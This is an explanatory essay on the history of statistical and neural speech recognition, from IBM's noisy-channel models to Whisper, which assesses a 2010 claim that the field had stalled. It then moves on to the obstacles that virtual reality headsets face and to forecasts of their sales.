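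Jelinek and his colleagues imagined the speaker's words passing through a noisy channel and coming out as sound, so that the recogniser has to work back to the words. Let *W* be a sequence of words and *A* the recorded sound. The recogniser should choose the *W* that is most probable given *A*. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, turns this round:

P(*W* | *A*) = P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*A*)

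P(*A*) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and look for the words that maximise P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*). The acoustic model estimates the first factor, which is the probability of this sound if someone says these words. The language model estimates the second, which is the probability that anyone would say these words at all.

The acoustic model is a hidden Markov model. It represents a word as a chain of states, each standing for part of a sound. Every hundredth of a second the model emits one acoustic symbol, from an alphabet of 200 in IBM's case, and then either stays in the same state or moves to the next, each with a fixed probability. If the chance of staying is 80%, the model spends an average of five steps (1 / 0.2), or a twentieth of a second, in that state, but it can stay longer, so it can allow for slow speakers. The model is called Markov because the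 next step depends only on the current state, and hidden because the recogniser receives only the symbols and has to infer the states from them.

A program estimates these probabilities from recordings and their transcripts. It starts with rough guesses, works out which states probably produced which symbols, and uses the result to improve the guesses. It repeats these last two steps until the probabilities barely change.

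IBM's language model was cruder still, predicting each word from the two before it using counts of three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a collection of text. People constantly say trigrams that never occur in the collection. A probability of zero would make those impossible to recognise, so the team mixed in the counts for pairs and single words. For example, a word might never follow the previous two in the collection, but follow the last one 1% of the time and make up 0.1% of the text. With weights of 0.6 for trigrams, 0.3 for pairs and 0.1 for single words, its probability would be 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0031.

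Now suppose a customer asks for "a roll of grey tape", which sounds almost the same as "a roll of great ape". With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

| | "grey tape" | "great ape" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sound, given the words | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| Probability of the first word after "roll of" | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Probability of the second word, given the two before it | 0.05 | 0.001 |
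| Product | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

The sound fits "great ape" slightly better, but the program rates "grey tape" about 67 times as likely. After "the zoo bought a", it would probably choose "great ape" for the same sound. It gets both right without using any information about what tape or an ape is.

A real recogniser can't score every possible sentence separately, so it works through the recording step by step and keeps only the best-scoring route to each state. A worse route to the same state can never score higher later.

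Many experts disliked this approach. Linguists knew that human language has structure that such simple models cannot represent, and artificial intelligence researchers doubted that the models could capture higher-level knowledge such as meaning. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, answer that the method is an approximation and is not meant to describe what language really is. According to Liberman's comment under *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), Jelinek's favourite word for such language models was "moronic", but he thought it was hard to do provably better.

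His team did try to use linguistics. Stan Petrick, an IBM linguist, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The team also added information about parts of speech, but it didn't help.

### From IBM to the shops

IBM began with its own artificial grammar, which generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". The grammar's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words at each point, was about 7. Jelinek gives a perplexity of 2 for ARPA's task, but he calls it by the name of a later task, so the comparison may not be reliable.

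Around 1978 the group switched to real sentences taken from IBM's office correspondence. By 1984 it had Tangora, which took dictation in nearly real time with a vocabulary of 5,000 words (later versions reached 20,000). Users first had to train it to their own voices, and they had to pause between words. Jelinek named it after Albert Tangora, who in 1923 typed 147 words a minute for an hour.

James and Janet Baker had developed the same method independently at Carnegie Mellon. In 1974 their Dragon system got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for the earlier Hearsay-I, but it ran five to ten times slower. Harpy, ARPA's winning system, adopted only part of the statistical approach. It used Dragon's idea of a single network but left out the transition probabilities, according to its designer's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*.

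DARPA (formerly ARPA) returned to speech in the mid-1980s and changed how it judged the work. Charles Wayne, who started a new programme there in 1986, gave every research group the same training recordings and the same automatic scoring. One early task, Resource Management, used questions about navy ships. IEEE's slides describe a collection of 25,000 utterances from 160 speakers, with a vocabulary of about 900 words. There were six rounds of tests between March 1987 and June 1990, and the groups had a few days to return their results. The scoring didn't include speed, so a good result didn't mean that a system was practical.

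Some researchers said the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But a group could now change one part of its system and see whether the error rate fell, and other groups could copy what worked. Liberman thinks the tests also sustained funding, because they gave DARPA proof of gradual progress when the technology had no big commercial success. ARPA's first programme, by contrast, had set one target for the end of five years, so once Harpy hit it, the agency had no regular results to show that another five years would bring more progress.

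Kai-Fu Lee, a student of Reddy's at Carnegie Mellon, built Sphinx in 1987 by combining Dragon's hidden Markov models with Harpy's beam search. It recognised continuous speech without being trained for each user. Its successor, Sphinx-II, had the best accuracy in DARPA's 1992 tests. By 1996 laboratory systems with large vocabularies had average word error rates of 5% to 10% on continuous speech from any speaker.

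The Bakers had founded Dragon Systems in 1982 to sell dictation software. In 1984 they licensed a recogniser to the makers of the Apricot personal computer, but they didn't release a continuous dictation product, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, until 1997. It cost $695, had a vocabulary of 23,000 words and accepted about 100 words a minute. Each buyer spent about 45 minutes training it. Huang and colleagues, who include James Baker, say the company succeeded by simplifying its methods to get the best recognition that would run in real time on the desktop computers people already had, rather than by developing radically new algorithms.

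NaturallySpeaking sold very well for a product of its kind, and people paid full price for it. Investors did worse, because in 2000 the Belgian company Lernout & Hauspie bought Dragon Systems with its own shares and filed for bankruptcy within months, after an accounting scandal. The software passed to new owners and stayed on sale.

Telephone companies and airlines were also installing recognisers that prompted callers for a name or a city. These worked when the range of answers was small, but they could be maddening. In an example from IEEE's slides, a caller says "Boston" and the system suggests "Austin". The caller says no and, when prompted, repeats "Boston", but the system suggests "Austin" again, which any human listener would have ruled out.

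Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, judged speech recognition good enough for many useful applications but significantly worse than human listeners. It worked reasonably well with careful speakers in quiet places, but even slight noise or an unfamiliar vocabulary could make it much worse. Dictation at a desk was therefore a real market, but a far smaller one than the general conversation with machines imagined in science fiction, and accuracy would soon stop improving for some years.

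### What Pierce got right

Pierce's criticism of 1960s research methods holds up best. Teams built elaborate systems from which the next team learned little, and progress became steady only when researchers adopted the measured comparisons he had found missing. He was also right that general speech recognition was far away. Consumer dictation software arrived 28 years after his letter, and users still had to train it on their voices.

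Pierce was also right that listeners rely on what they already know. In the statistical method, the language model supplies knowledge that the sound lacks. But Pierce wrongly assumed that this knowledge had to resemble a native speaker's. Much of it could be obtained by counting words in a large enough body of text, which takes no intelligence. The Stanford reply had left this possibility open, although with grammar in mind rather than word counts.

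The assumption that transcription requires understanding lasted a long time, even at Bell Labs. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989) still called transcription "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message, although Tangora had by then been transcribing office letters read aloud for five years.

Pierce was unusually well placed to see the alternative, because Claude Shannon had founded communication theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. The blog post *can be aptly compared with challenges* (2008) makes this point about Pierce's earlier committee on machine translation, and suggests that its members were so taken with the new formal theories of grammar that they expected progress to come from linguistics. Pierce also believed that engineers should wait for the science. Speech recognition engineers didn't wait, and they built useful products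 with a model of language that everyone knew was wrong.

His advice about money is harder to fault. A company that followed it in 1969 and stayed out of speech recognition for a decade missed very little, because there was almost nothing to sell. Supporters who correctly expected a recovery expected it too soon. In 1976 Reddy predicted a connected speech system for $20,000 within ten years. Dragon offered one to the public 21 years after his prediction, for $695 plus the cost of a PC.

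## Speech recognition since 2001

Dictation software was selling by 2001, but progress towards computers that could follow ordinary conversation seemed to stop that year. In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead on his blog, and many programmers agreed. Six years later a Microsoft system transcribed telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers.

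### What the "80%" measured

The main evidence in *Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010) was a chart from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran DARPA's common tests. One long-running test used Switchboard, a collection of phone calls between strangers on a set topic. In an early trial, a recogniser got about 78% of the words wrong. By 2001 the best systems had a word error rate of about 20%. Fortner generalised from this that recognition accuracy had "topped out at 80%". He added that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had found the situation unchanged in 2006.

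A commenter at EconLog (2010), an economics blog, pointed out within days that Fortner had reproduced only the Switchboard line from the chart, which ended in 2002. Another line, for conversational speech, continued to 2004 and was still improving. Fortner also said that NIST last tested conversation in 2002, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone conversations until the autumn of 2004.

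Comparing different lines is also risky, because some calls are easier to recognise than others. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues report results for one recogniser on two kinds of call from NIST's 2003 test in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*. The recogniser got 24.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard calls and 17.9% on calls from Fisher, a newer collection. NIST could have made the technology appear to improve by seven percentage points just by switching from Switchboard to Fisher calls.

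Results on identical recordings avoid this problem, and they improved too. BBN, an American research company, and LIMSI, a French laboratory, reduced their error rate on DARPA's progress test from 17.5% in 2003 to 13.5% in 2004. They also cut the computing time for an hour of speech from 20 days to 18 hours. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar gain on the 2003 test, from a previous best error rate of 20.4% to 16.1% with IBM's 2004 system.

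Much of this came from more data, which Fortner thought had stopped helping. When BBN's engineers went from 370 hours of recorded calls to 2,300, and added the transcripts to their language model, errors on the 2003 test fell from 24.6% to 21.5%. That is a real gain, but a small one for six times as much speech. If every further sixfold increase cut errors by the same proportion, halving them would take about 12,000 times as much speech, or 28 million hours. Fortner was wrong about data, but more data alone was not going to close the gap with human listeners.

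From 2005, NIST's tests in this series covered meetings instead of phone calls, so readers of the chart in 2010 could not tell whether accuracy on phone calls had stalled after 2004 or NIST had stopped measuring it.

The 80% figure was also for one difficult task. *You can help improve ASR* (2011), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives typical rates for easier tasks and for people.

| Task | Word error rate |
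|---|---|
| Strings of digits | A small fraction of 1% |
| Dictation, with software adapted to the speaker | About 5% |
| Phone calls, BBN and LIMSI's 2004 system | 13.5% |
| One human transcript compared with another | 1% to 10% |

### Fortner's argument and the replies

Flat accuracy was only the start of Fortner's case. He wrote that DARPA had "declared victory and withdrew", and that none of the projects in Microsoft's speech group still aimed at human-level recognition. News mentions of Dragon NaturallySpeaking had peaked in 1999 and those of speech recognition in 2002. (Press coverage of DB2 faded as well, because people were using it.)

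Fortner attributed the plateau to the way recognisers choose the likeliest words. The meaning of a sentence often depends on one or two unlikely words, which this method tends to get wrong. Attempts to make computers understand meaning had gone badly. Microsoft's MindNet, which built a network of word meanings from dictionary definitions, ended in 2005 without resolving ambiguities in text. Fortner concluded that speech recognition needed artificial intelligence first, which is close to what Pierce had written in 1969.

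As support, Fortner quoted leading researchers who had written that nobody could collect separate data for every type of speech. The quotation seems to come from Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009), a group that included a co-founder of Dragon Systems and a Microsoft researcher. Fortner read it as an admission that the approach had reached a dead end. But the researchers went on to propose studying how people recognise speech, so they evidently thought a different approach might work.

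Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the telephone speech company SpeechCycle, responded in the trade magazine Speech Technology with *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He argued that an accuracy figure is meaningless without a task, and that well-tuned commercial recognisers got over 90% of their inputs right on average. He accepted that DARPA had cut some projects in 2001, but said that after the attacks of 11 September it moved money into interpreting huge volumes of foreign speech and text. DARPA also paid for the work on phone calls that BBN, LIMSI and IBM did between 2002 and 2004. It therefore withdrew later and less completely than Fortner implied.

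Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* accepted that desktop dictation was in decline, but objected that Fortner had almost ignored mobile phones. Google had put voice input on Android phones, and Dragon's dictation app was popular on the iPhone. Users disagreed about these products in the comments on Slashdot's *Rest In Peas* (2010). One said he hardly typed anything on his phone any more, while another said he got gibberish unless he put on an American accent.

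A programmer in the same discussion had worked on telephone systems that gave callers mental-health tests. The systems recognised prescripted commands easily. They had much more trouble when callers recited "1-A-2-B-3-C" as fast as they could, because callers began each sound before finishing the last. They also struggled when callers listed every animal they could think of, because one animal gives few clues to the next. This fits Pieraccini's point and shows why success with a fixed menu was weak evidence that a machine would soon follow a conversation.

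The programmer Jeff Atwood sided with Fortner. In Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, he reported saying "balloon boy" to Google's iPhone app, which searched for "blue boy". But he also described a man who read a poem to his computer in 2004 and got nonsense back. When the man repeated the test in 2008, after five minutes of training, the software got all but two words right. The test involved only one speaker and one poem, but the improvement fits poorly with the claim that the technology had stood still.

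Atwood's better argument was that people probably wouldn't want to talk to computers even if recognition were perfect, because a mouse is often quicker and an office full of people giving orders to their machines would be unbearable. This objection applies less to phones, since typing on a small screen is slow and the user's hands may be busy.

Most of the people in this argument had a commercial interest in it. Pieraccini's company depended on speech recognition. *Is Speech Recognition Dead?* (TTE Transcripts, 2010), which dismissed the industry's claims of 98% accuracy, apparently came from a transcription business. Their customers' spending was better evidence than their opinions.

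### Who went on paying

Call centres were one group of customers for speech systems. Callers used the systems to check flights, reserve train seats and manage bank accounts, and companies paid for them because they left fewer calls for employees to handle. Speech Strategy News (2010), a trade newsletter, reported in January that suppliers usually charged a fairly steep annual fee for each telephone line. One supplier had just begun to offer a version limited to 500 words at a time for $7.99 a month. Huang and colleagues also count telephone systems as a commercial success, although many callers hated them.

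Hospitals also bought speech recognition. Doctors already dictated their notes for typists, so a recogniser could produce a draft for the typist to correct. In 2008 Nuance, the American company that by then owned Dragon NaturallySpeaking, paid about $360 million for eScription, which sold software for this purpose. Nuance's revenue was about $950 million in the financial year that ended in September 2009. That figure includes scanning software and transcription services, so it overstates the market for recognition itself, but it is far more than the industry could have earned if its products had worked only in demonstrations.

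Customers would pay for dictation but not for transcripts of conversation because correcting a draft saves time only when the error rate is low. Someone who types 40 words a minute spends 1.5 seconds on each word. If checking a draft takes half a second per word, plus six seconds per error, correcting it takes 0.5 + 6*e* seconds per word, where *e* is the error rate. This is faster than typing when *e* is below about 17%. At 5%, it takes 0.8 seconds per word, saving nearly half the time. Atwood had considered using a recogniser to transcribe his podcast, and expected to correct every third or fourth word. At those rates, correcting the draft would take 2 to 2.5 seconds per word, so he was right to prefer typing from scratch.

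Some users also found the software useful enough to adapt their speech to it. A commenter at Language Log taught himself an accent in which he pronounced almost every written letter, which cut his error rate from 2% or 3% to about 0.5%. Another commenter dictated organic chemistry with an error rate under 1% and thought the software worked best on long words.

All of this was visible in 2010. Nuance published its accounts, the newsletter covered prices, and anyone could ring an airline to try its phone system. This evidence of unsubsidised use, meaning that customers paid the full cost, showed that speech recognition had at least achieved niche survival, though not that machines would ever transcribe conversation well.

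### How neural networks replaced one component

The old systems divided speech into slices of a hundredth of a second and described each slice *x* with a few dozen measurements. For every state *s* of the hidden Markov model, the recogniser then needed p(*x* | *s*), the probability of those measurements if the speaker was in that part of a sound. Engineers calculated it with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves:

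p(*x* | *s*) = *w*₁N₁(*x*) + *w*₂N₂(*x*) + …

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre and spread, and the weights *w* add up to 1. With enough curves, a mixture can approximate almost any pattern, but it may need a great many. Some of BBN's 2004 models had 843,000 curves. Training also fits each curve mainly to the slices near its centre, so examples of one sound do little to improve the model of another.

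A deep neural network does the same job with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a fixed curve. Seide, Li and Yu, who published an influential test at Microsoft in 2011, fed their network 11 neighbouring slices at a time. The numbers passed through seven layers of 2,048 units, and a final layer gave a probability for each of 9,304 states. During training, a program repeatedly adjusted the weights to make the correct state more probable. The lower layers are used for every state, so each example helps to train them for all the sounds.

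The network's output is P(*s* | *x*), the probability of the state given the sound, whereas the hidden Markov model needs the reverse. Bayes' rule gives the conversion:

p(*x* | *s*) = P(*s* | *x*) × p(*x*) / P(*s*)

The recogniser can again ignore p(*x*), so it just divides the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives a probability of 30% to silence, which makes up 20% of all slices, and 10% to a rare consonant that makes up 0.1%. The scores are 1.5 and 100, so the sound is much stronger evidence for the consonant, even though the network gave silence the higher probability.

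Engineers could keep the rest of the old system, namely the hidden Markov model, the pronunciation dictionary, the language model and the search. Huang and colleagues consider this the hybrid's main advantage because it preserved decades of earlier work. The old system also supplied the training labels, by assigning each slice of a transcribed recording to a state in the hidden Markov model.

Researchers had already applied neural networks to speech recognition in the late 1980s, but most gave up during the 1990s. They had too little data and computing power, and they struggled to train networks with many layers because the corrections shrank as they passed back through the layers. By 2009, researchers had far more recordings, graphics chips that sped up the arithmetic, and a way to prepare a network one layer at a time.

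### From Switchboard to human parity

Seide, Li and Yu trained a deep neural network system and a Gaussian system on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls. A year later, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. It compared the Microsoft figures with those of Gaussian systems trained on much more speech.

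| Test calls | Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours | Neural network, 309 hours | Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test | 23.6% | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| Fisher part of NIST's 2003 test | 27.4% | 18.5% | 18.6% |

Replacing one component cut errors by about a third, as much as a sixfold increase in data had done for the old method. This is good evidence that the Gaussian mixtures had greatly limited accuracy. The result was not yet a record, because IBM's 2004 system had already reached an error rate of 16.1% on the whole 2003 test by running several large models one after another. But the neural network's result mattered because it came from a single pass and a much smaller collection of speech, which left plenty of room for improvement.

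Gains elsewhere were smaller. Hinton and colleagues report that the error rate on YouTube videos fell from 52.3% to 47.6%, which was still too high for a useful transcript.

Error rates on Switchboard kept falling quickly. IBM reached 8.0% on the 2000 test in 2015. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reported 5.8% for Microsoft's system, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, which are less focused than calls between strangers, the figures were 11.0% and 11.3%.

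Microsoft's margin over the transcribers was 0.1 points, or about 21 of the roughly 21,400 words in the Switchboard part of the test, which is well within sampling error. The comparison also depended on who did the transcribing. According to Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy*, IBM later reached a 5.5% error rate but put the human rate at 5.1%, so by IBM's standard neither company's system had quite caught up. Researchers who later got down to 4.3% acknowledged that most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training data. "Human parity" was a fair description of the result on these recordings, but not of how well the system would have understood strangers in a noisy kitchen.

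### Whisper and the state of the art in 2026

By then many researchers were replacing the rest of the old system as well. They trained one network to turn sound directly into text, instead of joining an acoustic model to a dictionary and a language model. The best-known example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, nearly 300 times as much as BBN had in 2004. Many of the transcripts were imperfect, but the variety of voices, microphones and languages made up for this.

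Whisper's advantage showed mainly on speech unlike the usual test recordings. Its developers compared it with an earlier network that did equally well on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Whisper made about 55% fewer errors on average on a dozen or so other collections. Researchers had been tuning their systems to the tests, and good scores on familiar recordings had overstated how well the systems would do elsewhere.

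LibriSpeech's clean recordings are now too easy to be informative. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), a page on a benchmark-tracking site, reports word error rates of 1.5% to 2% for modern systems, which is about as low as mistakes in the reference transcripts allow.

Accents are a smaller obstacle than they were in 2010. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) tested five systems on English spoken by people with six other first languages, including Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. The best systems had error rates of about 5% on sentences read aloud and about 6% on spontaneous speech, although the systems differed widely in how they treated hesitations and repeated words.

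Conversation among several people is still hard to transcribe. Codesota notes that on the more difficult recordings, no system comes close to humans at working out both what people said and who said it. Speakers who switch languages also cause errors. Language Log's *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda* is named after part of an automatic transcript of a talk whose speaker gave its title in Turkish. The system transcribed "Konuşma Tanıma", which means speech recognition, as "canoe schemata nama". Any English listener would have noticed that the words were in another language, even without understanding them.

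Networks like Whisper also sometimes produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, especially during pauses, which older recognisers rarely did. In 2024, researchers found invented passages in about 1% of the Whisper transcripts they checked. Word error rate counts an invented word like any other mistake, but readers are more likely to spot a garbled sentence than a plausible false one, which matters a great deal in a medical record.

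### What the evidence supported in 2010

Fortner was right that the established method was giving poor returns, and specialists agreed. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005) had written in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* that systems were still improving but that the core acoustic step had stayed essentially the same for decades. In *Ouch*, Cohen and Wegmann (2013) still called recognisers built on hidden Markov models "maddeningly brittle".

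He mistakenly inferred from the failure of one method that the goal was out of reach. He raised the question of whether computers face a fundamental limit in understanding language, but wrote that it didn't need an answer, because progress had halted and researchers had given up. It did need an answer, because a stalled method shows that a goal is out of reach only if every other method would stall too. People's ability to transcribe speech well was an obvious reason to doubt that.

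Studies of individual components offered better evidence. *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010), published by Nuance researchers two months before the obituary, examined a known flaw in hidden Markov models. These models treat neighbouring slices of sound as independent once the state is known, although real speech changes smoothly. When the researchers rearranged recorded data to make the assumption true, the errors almost disappeared. This did not produce a better model, but it traced much of the trouble to one replaceable assumption about sound rather than to the computer's inability to understand meaning.

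Researchers from Toronto had also publicly presented a possible replacement in December 2009, at a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition. Their neural network identified individual speech sounds in read sentences with an error rate of 23.0%, lower than that of any earlier published system. Microsoft's researchers were already working with the Toronto group to compare the network with other recognisers, so Fortner's picture of Microsoft was out of date when he published it. One of those Microsoft researchers was Li Deng, who co-wrote the 2009 paper that Fortner seems to have quoted as a sign of defeat.

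Neural networks had even begun to improve the transcription of phone calls. LIMSI's 2004 system used one in its language model, which lowered the error rate by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. In 2006, Chen and colleagues described neural methods as increasingly successful.

None of this justified a confident prediction of recovery. The Toronto result came from a small collection of carefully read sentences, and many ideas that worked on such material had failed on real conversation. Neural networks had already disappointed speech researchers once. A careful reader in May 2010 could have concluded that the Gaussian method was nearly exhausted, that at least one serious alternative existed, and that call centres and hospitals would sustain the industry while researchers tried it. The first large test on phone calls came out the following year.

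## Virtual reality

Virtual reality revived around 2012, when smartphone parts fixed the worst fault of earlier headsets, much as speech recognition revived after engineers replaced one weak component. Headset sales rose for years but peaked in 2021, and the technology is now in its second long slump.

### From the laboratory to the Virtual Boy

A virtual reality headset shows each eye its own picture and redraws both as the wearer's head moves, so the wearer seems to be inside the scene. Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist then at Harvard, demonstrated the idea in 1968. His display showed wire-frame drawings on two miniature cathode-ray tubes and used half-silvered mirrors, so the drawings seemed to float in the real room. A mechanical arm hanging from the ceiling measured head position. Sutherland thought the illusion of depth depended less on the slight difference between the two pictures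 than on how they changed when the viewer moved.

For the next fifteen years the work stayed mostly in universities, the American armed forces and NASA. Then Jaron Lanier, who popularised the term "virtual reality", founded VPL Research to sell goggles and sensor gloves. A complete VPL system could cost more than $100,000, so few people tried one, though many read about it. From 1991 a British company, later called Virtuality, put headsets in amusement arcades, where players paid a few dollars for a few minutes. Sega announced a headset for its home console but cancelled it in 1994.

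Nintendo released the Virtual Boy in 1995 for $180. It stood on a table and displayed everything in red. Nintendo had forecast sales of three million in Japan by the following March, but it sold about 770,000 worldwide and discontinued the machine within a year. Because the Virtual Boy did not track the user's head, which Sutherland considered essential, its failure is weak evidence against virtual reality, though it hurt the technology's reputation. VPL had already failed, and Virtuality became insolvent in 1997.

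Some customers kept using virtual reality. In 1999 Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, published a survey of places that relied on it for everyday work. He found people using it to simulate vehicles, check car cabin designs before building them, and treat phobias. He judged that the technology had "almost worked" five years earlier and now "barely works", and named delay as its most serious remaining shortcoming. Linden and Fenn were describing this market when they listed virtual reality as a niche in 2003.

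### The physical obstacles

When someone wearing a headset turns their head, a sensor has to measure the movement, the computer has to draw a new picture, and the screen has to show it. Until then, the old picture moves with the head. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds puts the scene 10 degrees out of place, about the width of a fist at arm's length. A delay of 20 milliseconds puts it 2 degrees out. John Carmack, a games programmer who became chief technology officer of the headset company Oculus, wrote in 2013 that people generally don't notice a delay below about 20 milliseconds.

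That is a tight limit, because at 60 pictures a second a single picture already lasts 16.7 milliseconds. Modern headsets show 90 or more a second. They also read the sensor again just before sending the finished picture to the screen, and shift the picture to match the head's latest position.

Normal eyesight can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, so a headset needs a resolution of roughly 60 pixels per degree to look as sharp as the real world. A headset's average resolution can be calculated by dividing the number of pixels across one eye's picture by the approximate field of view in degrees. MacTechNews' *Entlassungen in der Vision-Sparte bei Apple* lists Apple's Vision Pro headset at 3,660 by 3,200 pixels per eye.

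| Headset | Pixels across, per eye | Field of view | Pixels per degree | Weight on the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus developer kit, 2013 | 640 | 90° | 7 | 380 g |
| Oculus Rift, 2016 | 1,080 | 90° | 12 | 470 g |
| Meta Quest 3, 2023 | 2,064 | 110° | 19 | 515 g |
| Apple Vision Pro, 2024 | 3,660 | 100° | 37 | 600–650 g, with the battery on a cable |

To match the eye's resolution across a 100-degree field of view, a screen would need 6,000 pixels in each direction, or 36 million in all. Each of the Vision Pro's two screens has just under 12 million.

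Headsets have become heavier, moving further from the roughly 30 grams of ordinary spectacles. Most of a headset hangs in front of the face, and the strain on the neck grows with both weight and distance, so 500 grams centred 10 centimetres forward pulls as hard as a kilogram at 5 centimetres.

One cause of motion sickness is delay, which makes the scene lag behind the wearer's movement. Another is that a player who walks through a virtual landscape by pushing a thumbstick sees movement but feels none, which a faster screen can't fix. Designers avoid this second problem by keeping players in one spot or letting them jump from place to place, but that rules out many ordinary kinds of game. Headset fit also matters, and in 2020 Kay Stanney and colleagues traced much of women's greater sickness to headsets whose lenses would not adjust to the distance between the women's eyes.

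The least familiar obstacle is a conflict between focus and convergence, which 3D television glasses also cause. To look at something close, people turn both eyes inward until their lines of sight meet on it, while the lens in each eye adjusts to focus at that distance. The optics in nearly all headsets fix the focusing distance, often at one to two metres.

Suppose a headset's screen is in focus at two metres and the wearer looks at a virtual cup 30 centimetres away. If the wearer's eyes are 63 millimetres apart, their lines of sight must meet at an angle of 12 degrees, compared with 1.8 degrees for a real object two metres away. Opticians measure focus in dioptres, which are 1 divided by the distance in metres. A real cup at 30 centimetres would require 3.3 dioptres, but the screen requires 0.5, a mismatch of 2.8. As a rule of thumb, people tolerate a mismatch of about half a dioptre, so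 they can comfortably view virtual objects from one metre to the horizon, but not objects in their hands. In 2008 David Hoffman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used a display with several focusing distances to show that this conflict between where the eyes point and where they focus slows depth perception and tires the eyes.

### What smartphone parts changed

Palmer Luckey, a teenager who collected old headsets, built a prototype from a small flat screen, cheap lenses and motion sensors. In August 2012 his company, Oculus, asked the public for $250,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and raised $2.4 million. Backers could get a developer kit for $300. People who took apart the 2014 version found the front panel of a Samsung phone inside, with the Samsung logo still on it.

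Phone makers had spent billions on small, sharp screens and on motion sensors that cost a dollar or two and take hundreds of readings a second. These parts reduced the delay between head movement and image to a tolerable level, and they lowered the price of a headset far more than any investment justified by headset sales could have. Phone processors later made the cable and separate computer unnecessary. Facebook bought Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014 and released the Quest 2, a self-contained headset, for $299 in 2020. Phone parts did not resolve the conflict between the distance at which the eyes focus and the distance at which they converge, or the nausea people feel when they walk with a thumbstick, because phone makers had no need to solve either problem. Headsets also weigh more than phones because they need lenses, straps and a gap in front of the eyes.

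The Quest 2 arrived during the pandemic, when many people were stuck at home. In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, renamed the company Meta after the metaverse, a network of shared virtual places that he called "the next frontier" (quoted in Newsio, 2023). He hoped that it would reach a billion people within a decade, and promised to sell devices at or below cost. The target of a billion people is unusually useful for judging the technology's progress because it has both a number and a deadline.

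Investors lost patience first. Frier (2022) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg refuses to give up on the metaverse* that Meta's shares fell 20% after the company forecast much larger losses in Reality Labs, its headset and glasses division. In the third quarter of 2023, the division's revenue was $210 million, down 26% from a year earlier.

### Shipments and forecasts

The research firms IDC and Omdia both count headsets and display glasses as one market, but they disagree about whether it is growing. Display glasses look like thick spectacles and mostly show a flat screen from a phone or computer. The table's 2026 figures are unit forecasts from IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) and Omdia (2026), and its 2025 figures are calculated from those forecasts and the firms' growth rates.

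| | IDC | Omdia |
|---|---|---|
| Headsets, 2025 | About 4.4 million (mixed reality only) | About 6.3 million |
| Headsets, 2026 forecast | 3.2 million (mixed reality only) | 5.2 million |
| Display glasses, 2026 forecast | 3 million | About 1 million |
| Combined market, change in 2026 | +9.5% | −12% |

IDC uses "mixed reality" for headsets such as the Quest 3, whose cameras can also show the wearer the room. These make up nearly all the headsets it counts. IDC and Counterpoint Research disagree about the market's direction mostly because of display glasses, of which IDC counts three times as many. Both agree that headset sales are falling, and Counterpoint's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) puts the fall in the second quarter at 18%.

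Omdia's forecast of 6.2 million devices for 2026 already looks too high. *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Omdia later counted only 1.9 million from January to June, compared with about 3.1 million a year earlier. The forecast implies that about 7 million devices shipped in 2025, so to meet it, shipments in the second half of 2026 would have to rise by about 9% from a year earlier, after falling by 39% in the first.

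IDC has sharply lowered its growth forecast for 2026. In March 2025, IDC (2025) expected the combined market for headsets and display glasses to shrink by 12% that year and then grow by 87% in 2026, passing the 2021 peak of 11.2 million units. *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*, an IDC report with results up to June 2026, puts 2026 growth at 9.5%. Both percentages exclude glasses without a screen. IDC's forecasts for mixed reality headsets and display glasses now add up to 6.2 million units, a little over half the 2021 peak.

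All of this modest growth came from the glasses. IDC expects shipments of its main category of display glasses to rise by 110% in 2026 and shipments of mixed reality headsets to fall by 27%. So the forecast was much too high for the category as a whole and wrong about the direction for headsets.

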